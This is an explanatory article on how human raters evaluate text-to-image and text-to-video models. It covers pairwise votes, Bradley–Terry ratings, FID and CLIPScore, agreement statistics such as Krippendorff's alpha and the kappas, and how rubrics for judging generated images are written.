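# Human preference evaluation of image and video generators: rubrics, rater training and the reliability of votes

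## What is a human preference evaluation of generated images and video?

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt, and a text-to-video model makes a short clip from one. Many different pictures could satisfy a prompt such as "a fox reading a newspaper on a train", and some would be much better than others, so companies and researchers compare the models largely by asking people. In a human preference evaluation, people called raters look at what several models made from the same prompts and either score each output or pick the better one. The organisers then use the answers to rank the models.

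### One evaluation from start to finish

In *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a recent evaluation in detail. They had built an image generator for pictures that contain a lot of text, and they wanted to know how it compared with its rivals. They began with 61 short design requests in Chinese: 20 for posters, 20 for infographics and 21 for user interfaces.

Xu and colleagues then gave each system only one try per request and showed every rater the same resulting image. Image generators start from random noise and usually produce a different picture on every run, so if a team kept the best of ten tries for one system and the first try for another, the results would mostly reflect the number of tries.

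The rater's screen showed the request and two images. It did not name the systems that made them, since a famous name might sway the vote. The software put each image on the left or the right at random to guard against positional bias, a habit of favouring one side of the screen whatever is on it. Raters in *RubricRL* (2025) saw shuffled, unnamed images for the same reason. Xu and colleagues let their raters answer that A was better, B was better, the two tied or both were bad. They asked raters to put faithfulness to the request first, then the quality of the rendering, then the layout.

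That left 1,420 votes to combine. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some systems met stronger opponents than others. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system i a strength θᵢ and supposes that

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the votes most probable, counting a tie or a "both bad" as half a win for each side. The team then converted each strength θ to the Elo scale used in chess, with rating = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first with 1844, MOSS-Image second with 1699 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro third with 1661. By these ratings, GPT Image 2 should beat MOSS-Image about 70% of the time, and MOSS-Image should beat Seedream about 55% of the time.

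The display was blind, but the team that ran this vote had also built one of the competitors and chosen the requests. The votes were also sparse. The 61 requests and 11 competing configurations make 3,355 possible match-ups. Raters saw 1,045 of them, and at least 670 of those received a single vote. One vote doesn't show whether a second rater would have agreed, and Xu and colleagues give no figure for agreement.

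The two basic methods are pairwise comparison, in which a rater chooses between two outputs, and Likert scoring, in which a rater sees one output alone and scores it on a short ordered scale, usually from 1 to 5. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey of the field, lists both as common practice. Teams vary the details a good deal. For *PreviewDiff* (2026), nine raters picked the best of three outputs, once for style and once for content. The researchers removed the tie option because the styles often looked so alike that raters kept choosing it.

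The setting varies as well. Academic teams run small studies like that one to show that a new method works. Companies keep their own panels. In *Alchemist* (2025), professional assessors had to pass training and a test before they could vote, and the majority of three assessors decided each pair. In *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), three raters judged each video, and the developers averaged the human and automatic results, giving the human results twice the weight. Arenas are public websites where any visitor can vote between anonymous outputs, and the site turns the votes into a leaderboard. Researchers use arenas too. *TECCI* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, selected the models to test by their rank on one.

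### Why ask people at all?

Software can score images far more cheaply, and for years two automatic scores did most of the work.

The first is FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance. As *DALL-Eval* (2022) explains, it measures how far apart real and generated images are in the statistics of their features, which come from Inception v3, an image classifier. In practice a researcher runs thousands of real photographs and thousands of generated images through the classifier, keeps the list of numbers it computes for each image, and takes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of each pile. Then

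FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½),

and lower is better. FID describes a whole pile of images, so it cannot settle which of two pictures is nicer, and the prompt does not enter into it.

CLIPScore is meant to measure how well an image matches its prompt. It uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks, one for text and one for images, trained to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors. In the form that *TeTIm-Eval* (2022) uses, the score is the dot product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, and a higher score is supposed to mean a better match. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's Imagen model, notes that CLIP is bad at counting and that FID does not fully reflect what people see. The Imagen team brought in human raters for those reasons.

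*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compares both scores with human ratings of the same four models. Raters judged fidelity (how much the image looks like a real photograph) and prompt alignment (how well it matches the text).

| | Fidelity, raters (1–5) | FID (lower is better) | Alignment, raters (1–5) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
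|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 32.19 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 39.80 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | – | 4.78 | 0.76 |

Raters ranked GLIDE second and CogView2 third, although GLIDE had the worst FID and CogView2 the best. For text alignment, LAFITE got a higher CLIPScore than real photographs with human-written captions. LAFITE's developers had used CLIP in its training, which probably explains much of its high score. But Stable Diffusion also outscored the photographs without that help, even though raters could easily see the difference.

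Four old models alone would be weak evidence, but other papers report the same mismatch. *SDXL* (2023) presents a model with a worse FID than two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, although people clearly preferred its images. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), models edited images over five rounds. Human ratings of quality fell by 44% on average, while the mean CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), CLIP similarity correlated at about 0.4 with people's ratings of how well images fitted their prompts, though people's ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.7. Combining FID and CLIPScore did not solve the problem either. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025), a blend tuned on one dataset reached a rank accuracy of 30% on a set of human preferences, worse than either score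 alone.

A newer option is to have a large AI model act as judge. Xu and colleagues did this alongside their human vote, with GPT-6 scoring each image out of 100. Three ways of preparing the prompt nearly tied, at 95.6, 95.5 and 95.1, but human raters liked the lowest-scoring one best, by about 80 Elo points.

Teams still use automatic scores because they cannot assemble a panel of raters every time they have to decide when to stop training. *ORCA* (2026), for example, reports FID, computed on 30,000 generated images, among its main results.

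### The 2023 survey and what its pilot found

The complaint about FID was already familiar when Otani and colleagues made their comparison. Their bigger contribution was to show how poorly researchers were handling the alternative, human evaluation. They reviewed 37 text-to-image papers, mostly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022, and only 20 had any human evaluation. Of those, 18 gave the number of samples, but only four gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported inter-rater agreement, which measures how consistently different raters gave the same answer to the same item. Many had used fewer than 100 samples per model. Video evaluations had similar problems. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024) lists two 2023 papers, on VideoLDM and Tune-A-Video, that relied on four and five raters, with no training and no quality check.

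Otani and colleagues proposed a standard protocol for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each rater sees one image with its text and scores fidelity and alignment from 1 to 5. The researchers acknowledged that pairwise comparisons are easier for raters and tend to be more consistent, but objected that the results are only relative. An image can win because the other one is bad, and results from different years cannot be compared unless everyone keeps testing against the same old models. The team released its interface, its ratings and a template for reporting the details.

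Their pilot is a good reason to report those details. It used 200 image-caption pairs, half with generated images and half with real photographs, and compared questions that had the usual vague labels with more specific versions. The specific fidelity question, for instance, asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated. Specific wording raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment. That is a large gain from rewriting two questions, though 0.26 is still low.

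Changing only the raters mattered at least as much. When the only requirements were more than 5,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval record, raters spent a median of 12 seconds per item, agreed barely better than chance (0.11 and 0.10), and gave the generated images an average fidelity of 3.81 on a five-point scale. When the team admitted only raters in English-speaking countries, that average fell to 2.83. Raters with Amazon's own "Masters" badge took 25 seconds, agreed more closely (0.53 and 0.44), and gave an average of 2.65.

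For the full evaluation, the team used Masters and collected 15,000 ratings from 148 people in 30 hours, at five cents per rating. Alpha was 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment on ordinary captions. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately awkward prompts, it dropped to 0.13 and 0.19.

They also tested how many prompts an evaluation needs by repeatedly drawing random subsets of their 1,000 captions and checking whether the ranking held. Their paper gives two answers, more than 500 samples in one place and more than 100 prompts in another. The lower figure is best treated as a minimum, and only for models that differ as much as these four. Results were also less reliable with only a few ratings per image, and Stable Diffusion then occasionally beat real photographs on alignment.

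*SCOOTER* (2025) criticises the protocol for leaving out attention checks, which are trick questions that catch raters who click at random.

### Do newer papers report more?

At least seven image and video papers since November 2025 measure agreement, which none of the twenty papers Otani examined did. Alpha was 0.72 in *KnowVis* (2026), where raters first had to pass a qualification test, and 0.69 and 0.51 on the two prompt sets in *TerraVis* (2026). It averaged 0.58 in *TECCI*. The four raters of laboratory videos in *LabInstruct* (2026) reached 0.57 on Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for categories. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) checked alpha for each pair of models before comparing them. Attention checks are now used too. In *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026), they made up 10% of the assignments given to 120 raters,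 and some comparisons were repeated with the order swapped.

Other recent papers show little change from the field's practice in 2022. *UltraText Bench* (2026) used ten people for its human evaluation and acknowledges that it reports no agreement figure. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) relies on AI judges and leaves human ratings to future work.

It is hard to say how common the good practice has become, because nobody appears to have repeated Otani's count for the image and video papers of 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) says that many studies still omit the number of raters, their training and the quality control, but it cites Otani's survey for this, so it adds no new evidence. The closest recent count covers papers on long-form text generation. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 of them for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*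 and found that only about half included guidelines for raters.

### Close races

Sloppy measurement did less harm when the models differed widely in quality. In Otani's test, the best model led the runner-up on fidelity by half a point on a five-point scale, a gap that a fairly crude evaluation would have found. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable evaluation becomes both more important and harder as the models converge in quality.

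The MOSS-Image vote does not clearly separate second place from third. The 95% interval around MOSS-Image's rating runs from 1656 to 1741, which includes Seedream's rating of 1661. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats all votes as independent, even those from the same rater or about the same request. If MOSS-Image really wins 55% of its comparisons with Seedream, distinguishing that from an even split at the usual 95% level would take nearly 400 independent votes between the two. MOSS-Image received 457 votes in total, spread over ten opponents.

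## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over every pair of raters. However, raw agreement also counts matches that happen by chance. Two raters who each toss a coin to choose between image A and image B will agree about half the time.

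Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, showed 20 people with some design background the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens and asked which screen in each pair was better. On average, two of these raters picked the same screen 62.4% of the time. That may sound respectable, but A and B each received about half of the votes, so guessing alone would have produced 50%. The raters could only earn the remaining 50 points, and they earned 12.4 of them:

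(0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.248

They got about a quarter of the way from guessing to unanimity.

### Kappa and alpha

That calculation is an example of kappa, a family of statistics with the general form

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. The versions differ in how they estimate chance.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, using each rater's own answer frequencies to calculate the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ. If one rater gives answer c on a share p_c of the items and the other gives it on a share q_c, then Pₑ = Σ p_c q_c, summed over all possible answers.

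Fleiss' kappa allows more raters. Suppose m raters judge an item and n_c of them give answer c. The share of rater pairs who match on that item is

P_item = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

If three raters split two to one, one of their three pairs agrees, so P_item is 1/3. Pₒ is the average of P_item over all items. Fleiss' version calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled votes as Pₑ = Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of those votes that went to answer c. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics for language researchers, that this formula needs the same number of ratings for every item.

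Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement. It also starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement that would arise if the same labels had landed on the items at random. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Two observers, Meg and Owen, each put ten items into one of two categories. Suppose that the items are generated images and that the categories are "artifact", for a visible fault such as a malformed hand, and "fine".

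| Images | Meg's label | Owen's label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | artifact | artifact |
| 9 | artifact | fine |
| 1, 3 and 6 | fine | artifact |
| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | fine | fine |

Meg and Owen disagree on images 1, 3, 6 and 9, so raw agreement is 60% and Dₒ is 0.4. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, differ. With 14 "fine" labels and 6 "artifact" labels, Dₑ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. So α = 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095, which is only slightly above the 0 expected by chance.

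The kappas give similar results. Meg flags 20% of the images and Owen 40%, so Cohen's Pₑ is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, and κ = 0.04 / 0.44 = 0.09. Pooling the labels gives 30% "artifact", so Fleiss' Pₑ is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and κ = 0.02 / 0.42 = 0.05. Alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa here only because the first slip is not put back before the second is drawn, which matters with 20 slips but hardly at all with thousands.

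Alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ more in practice when ratings are missing, as they usually are in crowd studies. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted half of the ratings at random from simulated data. Alpha stayed within 1% of its true value, but Fleiss' kappa, which they could compute only on the items that still had every rating, came out about 25% too low. Alpha still needs at least two ratings per item, so it could not be calculated from the hundreds of MOSS-Image match-ups that received a single vote.

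The chance correction also explains why two studies with the same raw agreement can have different kappas. In *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, raters could choose either clip or call a tie. Their raw agreement was 63.3%, almost the same as for the phone screens, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the phone screens. With a third answer available, raters agree by chance less often (about 43% of the time, calculated from the two *MSBench* figures), so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa.

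### When almost every answer is the same

Suppose 95% of images are fine and raters must flag the faulty ones. Two raters who always answer "fine" would agree perfectly, and two who each flag 5% of the images at random would still agree about 90% of the time. Because chance agreement is so high, actual agreement can exceed it only slightly, and a few disagreements are enough to lower the chance-corrected score substantially.

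*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators would produce hateful scenes with animal characters in place of people, and the generators usually did. Two raters labelled each of 13,124 images as hateful or not, rather than judging which images they preferred. They agreed on 96.0% of the images, but alpha was only 0.562.

The study reports enough counts to recalculate that number. The two raters disagreed on 521 images, so Dₒ = 521 / 13,124 = 0.0397. Of the 26,248 labels, 24,999 were "hateful" and 1,249 were "not hateful". Two labels drawn at random from this set would differ with probability 0.0906, which gives 1 − 0.0397 / 0.0906 = 0.562.

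Chu's raters agreed 96% of the time despite the low kappa, a result statisticians often call the kappa paradox. Some prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible answers, it uses Pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of labels that went to one of them. On Chu's counts, AC1 is 0.96, the same as raw agreement. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of chatbot answers, found a slightly larger difference between the two statistics. On a question to which raters said yes only 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. According to Zapf and colleagues, Krippendorff thinks the supposed paradox comes from misunderstanding what expected agreement means.

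When one of Chu's raters called an image hateful, the other agreed 98% of the time, but when one chose the rare label, not hateful, the other agreed only 58% of the time. The low alpha therefore matters for anyone using these labels to find the harmless images. The disagreements hardly affect the study's main result, that 95.9% of the images were hateful. However a third rater had settled the 521 disputed images, that share would have stayed between 93% and 97%.

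If faults are rare in an artifact check, a report should give the raw agreement, the agreement corrected for chance and the agreement on the faulty images, because any one of these alone can mislead.

### Near misses on a scale

So far, all disagreements have counted equally. This is the nominal version of alpha, in which the distance between two answers is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. It makes sense for labels such as "poster" and "photograph", but it is too harsh for a five-point Likert scale, where a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

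The ordinal version weights each disagreement by how far apart the two answers are:

δ²(c, k) = (n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k) / 2)².

Here n_c is the number of times raters used step c in the data, and the sum runs from step c to step k. Krippendorff illustrates the formula with 40 ratings in which the steps from 1 to 5 occur 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times. The distance between 1 and 2 is (9 + 13 − 11)² = 121, and between 1 and 5 it is (40 − 6)² = 1,156, nearly ten times as much. In that example, nominal alpha is 0.743 and ordinal alpha is 0.815. *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes the ordinal distance as usually reducing to the squared difference in rank. That is exact when raters use all the steps equally often. Otherwise, for the same difference in rank, the distance is larger across steps that raters used more often.

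The choice of distance can change alpha greatly. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists grade 50 breast cancer samples. On a measure with ten levels, exact agreement was only 10% and nominal alpha was 0.20, but ordinal alpha was 0.81. The pathologists rarely gave the same grade, but they largely agreed on which samples were high and which were low.

The phone-screen raters had a similar but smaller problem. They chose among four answers, from "A much better" to "B much better", and some of them rarely chose either "much better" answer. Nominal alpha on the four answers was 0.104. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), a later paper on the same votes, reports an ordinal alpha of 0.265. So most of the apparent drop from 0.248 came from treating "better" and "much better" as unrelated answers. Readers need to know which distance a paper used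 to interpret the alpha it reports on a scale.

### Rankings, majorities and cycles

Sometimes raters put several outputs in order. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had panels of five designers compare the work of four image generators on each prompt, and turned each designer's choices into a ranking. The usual way to compare two rankings is Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Four images make six pairs. If one rater ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they differ only on B and C, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

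Tau can be low because raters answer at random, because they share only a weak common order and vary a lot individually, or because they split into groups with firm but different tastes. Zhu and colleagues combine tau with two other statistics to tell these cases apart.

One is the majority share on a pair, meaning the share of raters who side with the more popular item. With five raters it can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Random voters split 3–2 in 62.5% of cases, 4–1 in 31.25% and 5–0 in 6.25%, for an average of 0.69. (The paper lists the random average as 0.625, which is really the probability of a 3–2 split. The designers' average of 0.74 is therefore closer to guessing than that comparison makes it look.)

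In a Condorcet cycle, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This can happen even if every rater is consistent. For example, if three raters rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each majority is two to one and no item beats both of the others. The Bradley–Terry model gives every system a single strength, so it cannot represent a cycle.

| What the raters are doing | Average tau | Average majority share, five raters | Prompts with a cycle, four items |
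|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at random | 0 | 0.69 | 21% |
| Following a weak shared order | Somewhat above 0 | Somewhat above 0.69 | Below 21% |
| Voting in three or more factions | Depends on the factions | Depends on the factions | Can be well above 21% |

Zhu and colleagues found fewer cycles than chance would give on all nine of their criteria, significantly fewer on four, and concluded that they could rule out factions. I would not go that far, because two factions produce no cycles. If three designers share one ranking and two share another, the larger group wins every pair and the majority order is consistent. To detect two factions, researchers have to check whether the same raters keep siding with each other from prompt to prompt.

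### How certain is the figure?

Alpha and kappa are estimates from a sample of items, and a different sample would have given a different value. Researchers usually use a bootstrap interval to show how much the value would vary between samples. They draw items at random from the data, keeping all of each item's ratings and putting each item back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some items appear more than once and others not at all. The researchers then compute alpha on the new set, repeat the procedure about a thousand times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

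For Meg and Owen, the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.63, so ten images are not enough to tell whether they agree well or disagree systematically.

Zapf and colleagues advise against the quicker textbook formula for calculating a confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa. The formula's standard error is correct only if the true kappa is zero, and in their simulations its intervals missed the true value far too often. The bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time, especially with 200 items. On one of the cancer measures, the formula gave an interval from 0.54 to 0.71, while the bootstrap gave 0.42 to 0.78.

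Bootstrapping by drawing items assumes that the items are independent, but in image evaluations they often aren't. The 600 pairs of phone screens came from only 100 prompts, and Chu's 13,124 images came from 65 source scenes. Drawing whole prompts or scenes would be safer. Drawing items also ignores chance differences in which raters signed up. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* includes a simple check for this. Removing any one rater left alpha between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single rater was responsible for the result.

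### What counts as good agreement?

Many papers describe their level of agreement with a word as well as a number. On the most popular scale, which Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". Researchers who use alpha tend to be stricter. They commonly accept values of 0.80 or more as reliable, draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower.

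These cut-offs are conventions, and they conflict. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two raters compared 350 pairs of images and reached an alpha of 0.60, which the paper describes both as moderate and as below the customary minimum. Otani's full evaluation, with alphas of 0.41 and 0.48 on ordinary captions, would count as moderate on one scale and be rejected on the other.

No single threshold for alpha could work for every study, because alpha depends on the mix of answers, the number of options and the distance function as well as on the raters. James reports a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with replication, which means repeating the rating exercise and checking how closely the results match. That seems more useful than describing agreement with an adjective, because a team comparing two models needs its ranking to hold with a new group of raters, and it can hold even when alpha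 is below all the usual thresholds.

### Why a panel can be steadier than its members

If three quarters of all people would prefer image A to image B, two people chosen at random will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), almost exactly the figure for the phone screens. A majority of five people will pick A about 90% of the time, and two separate panels of five will agree with each other 81% of the time. Panels agree more often than individuals because individual deviations partly cancel out in a majority vote.

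For scores, statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters and plain error. If a single rater's score has reliability r, then averaging k independent raters leaves the differences between items alone and divides the rest of the variance by k. The reliability of the average is

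R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

In *MSBench*, the average of five raters' aesthetics scores had a reliability of 0.68. This implies a reliability of only about 0.30 for one rater's score and about 0.9 for the average of 20 raters. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports both kinds of figure for the same grades. Alpha for one rater was 0.571, below the usual minimum, while the panel average had a reliability of 0.802, which is good by a common guideline for ICC. Both figures are correct, so readers have to check whether a paper is reporting the reliability of one rater or of the panel average.

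The choice of comparison matters for automatic judges too. In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 600 generated images. The raters had a kappa of 0.656 when each was compared with the majority of the other two. An automatic checker had a kappa of 0.720, but it was compared with the majority of all three. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is less noisy, so the checker's higher score does not prove that it was more accurate than a person.

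Some teams reduce noise by discarding items on which raters disagree. *Autoregressive Mosaics* had two raters and no third to break ties, so it kept only the pairs on which they agreed. An AI judge matched individual raters 74.8% of the time and matched the agreed verdicts 82.4% of the time, but the pairs behind the higher figure were easier to judge.

If opinion on a pair is evenly divided, averaging cannot settle it, however large the panel, and a new panel may well reverse the result. Averaging also does not remove a mistake that all the raters share.

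### Consistent raters and correct answers

Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one person answers the same question at different times, whereas the measures above compare different people. Researchers measure it by asking the same rater some of the questions again, ideally without pointing out the repeats.

Raters can be consistent in their own choices and still disagree with each other. Peng and colleagues went back to 13 of their 20 raters with the 106 pairs on which the group had split 10–10 or 11–9. Two raters agree slightly less than half of the time on such pairs. Yet when the 13 raters explained their choices and had the chance to change them, they kept 92.7%. This probably overestimates their consistency, because the screen showed their earlier choices and people like to stand by their decisions. Still, if most of the original votes had been careless, one would expect the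 raters to have changed more of them.

Agreement and consistency are both forms of reliability. Validity is whether the answers measure what the researcher wanted to know, and high agreement does not guarantee it. Raters who are supposed to judge realism might agree closely because they all reward sharpness. James warns that oversimplified guidelines can raise agreement, and that tight deadlines can too, by pushing raters towards the same superficial cues. Conversely, low agreement may come from a question that has several reasonable answers.

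In the hateful-image study, Chu and colleagues showed their raters the original scenes with human characters before labelling, so the raters knew which stereotype each animal picture was meant to convey. The 96.0% agreement therefore measures how consistently informed people applied a definition. Chu and colleagues did not test how often someone scrolling past the same picture without that context would recognise the stereotype.

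## What are raters asked to judge, and how is a rubric written?

An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows what question the raters answered. Most evaluations of generated images draw on the same five criteria, which can favor different images in the same pair.

Suppose the prompt is "a poster for a village bakery with three croissants on a blue plate and the words FRESH AT SEVEN". One model returns output A, a lovely picture with early light falling across a wooden table, but it has four croissants on the blue plate and the words read FRESH AT SEVAN. Another returns output B, which has three croissants on a blue plate and the right words, but the light is flat and one croissant melts into the rim of the plate.

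| Criterion | What the rater judges | Better output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alignment | How fully and correctly the image shows what the prompt asks for | B |
| Aesthetics | How pleasing the image looks, apart from whether it follows the prompt | A |
| Realism and artifacts | Whether things look believable and free of visible generation faults | A |
| Text rendering | Whether the words are correct and readable | B |
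| Overall preference | Which image the rater would choose, all things considered | Depends on the rater |

A baker who needs to print the image soon would probably choose B and ask for the plate to be redone, while someone who wants a picture for the kitchen wall might choose A without counting the croissants.

The criteria also overlap. SEVAN is a text-rendering fault, but because the prompt specified the words, it is also a prompt-alignment fault. Organisers who let raters mark it down under both headings count one fault twice. Realism and artifacts overlap too, but only partly. A watercolour can be free of artifacts and still look nothing like a photograph, so asking whether it looks real would penalise it unfairly.

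Teams group the same flaws under different criteria. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba, counts wrong anatomy under aesthetics, impossible shadows under quality and misspelled words under "creative generation". ImagenHub's *Human Evaluation*, a rating guideline for image generators, puts both unusual body parts and wrong shadows under "perceptual quality" and has no separate criterion for aesthetics. Aesthetics scores from different papers can therefore measure different things.

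### From a criterion to a rubric

Otani and colleagues got closer agreement just by making two questions more specific. A full rubric also defines the criterion, describes each score level, settles borderline cases in advance and lists what raters must ignore. Researchers call the descriptions of the score levels anchors, because they help raters use each score in the same way.

ImagenHub has three levels for perceptual quality:

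- 0: obvious distortions or artifacts make the objects unrecognisable.
- 0.5: the image feels unnatural or has minor artifacts, but the objects are still recognisable.
- 1: the image looks genuine.

The guideline adds examples of artifacts, such as watermarks and blurred faces, and of things that feel unnatural, such as a subject too large for its surroundings. This is much better than a bare three-point scale, but it leaves unclear how to score an obvious fault on a recognisable object. For example, most people would notice a seven-fingered hand in a portrait at first glance, so the fault is hardly minor, yet the hand is still recognisable. One rater could give 0 and another 0.5, and both could defend their score from the guideline. One more sentence would settle it, such as "an obvious fault on a recognisable object scores 0.5". Organisers choosing photographs for a magazine might prefer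 0, and either rule works if all the raters have it.

The list of things to ignore keeps the criteria separate. A rater checking the bakery poster for artifacts should ignore the fourth croissant, which is well drawn and wrong only because it doesn't match the prompt. When judging prompt alignment, the same rater should ignore the melted croissant.

### Requirements and qualities

OpenAI's developer guide *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (January 2026) separates requirements that an image must meet, which OpenAI calls gates, from qualities that it can have to varying degrees. One of its examples is a mobile checkout screen for an online shop. The prompt specifies the words "Checkout", "Place Order" and "Edit Cart", puts the order total directly above the main button, and forbids pop-ups, adverts and placeholder text.

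Two of the four criteria are pass/fail gates. An image passes on instruction following if it shows the right kind of screen with everything the prompt required, and on text rendering if the words are readable and correctly spelled. Raters grade the other two criteria, layout and the realism of the interface, from 0 to 5. For layout, 5 means clear and immediately usable, 3 means generally understandable with one notable problem, and 0 to 2 means problems seriously hinder use.

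To pass overall, an image must get through both gates and score at least 3 on both graded criteria. OpenAI warns against averaging, so a beautiful screen with a button that reads "Place Odrer" fails. (Other ways of combining criteria can change which model wins, as a later section shows.)

OpenAI wrote the full rubrics for a model judge, but their gaps would also cause problems for human raters. Under instruction following, an image passes if it has no unrequested components and fails if an unrequested component materially changes the interface. An unrequested component that doesn't materially change the interface meets neither condition. OpenAI's demonstration screen included shipping and payment sections that the prompt had not mentioned. The model judge passed it, but a strict human rater could have failed it.

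In another example, a flyer for a shop called Sunrise Coffee, the prompt and the criteria contradict each other. The prompt lists five lines of text, none of them the shop's name, and forbids any other words, but the criteria call for the name at the start of the layout. The model judge passed a flyer with the name on it and reported no extra words. An automatic text comparison flagged the name, but it also rejected two correct lines because its list of required text had dots and long dashes where the prompt had hyphens. If two people had rated a few flyers and compared notes, they would probably have found both the contradiction and the punctuation errors in the list.

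OpenAI suggests a much shorter set of questions for human raters. Raters say whether they would use the mock-up to develop a real product screen, pick a reason from a fixed list if they would not, and rate from 1 to 5 how clear it is to use. According to the guide, human raters contribute most on subjective points like these.

To keep human labels consistent over time, OpenAI recommends calibration. The team keeps a small set of whole images as anchor examples and has raters score them again periodically. If the scores for the same images rise, the raters have become more lenient, and a newer model that seems to have improved may not have. This advice is sensible but doesn't come from an experiment. The questions for human raters also seem less carefully written than those for the machine. The flyer section repeats the human questions for the checkout screen, so raters would have to say whether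 a coffee flyer would help them develop a product screen.

### One question or fifty-six?

Li and colleagues worked with professional artists to divide their criteria into five broad areas, 23 abilities and 56 facets. They wrote a question for each facet, such as whether the number of objects matches the prompt. Eighty raters with art-academy degrees scored images 0 for a clear defect, 1 for no visible defect or 2 for exceptional work. At least three raters judged each image, without knowing which model had made it.

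Raters scored only the facets that the team had assigned to the prompt, so no rater had to answer 56 questions about one image. Li and colleagues used the labels, which covered more than 130,000 pairs of prompts and images, to train a model judge that produces the benchmark's published scores.

Such fine divisions help developers find specific weaknesses that they could not identify from a single overall question. On Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 scored above 90 out of 100 for graphic design, but no model scored above 31.9 for obeying physical laws such as gravity and reflection.

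Some of the facets are less checkable than they sound. Judging whether a composition is "balanced, visually guided, and aesthetically pleasing" depends on taste as much as any overall question does, and it combines three questions in one. The anatomy facet covers both correctly jointed limbs and visible pores and fine lines in the skin. The best model scored 20.9 on it, but that score doesn't show whether the problem was the limbs or the skin detail.

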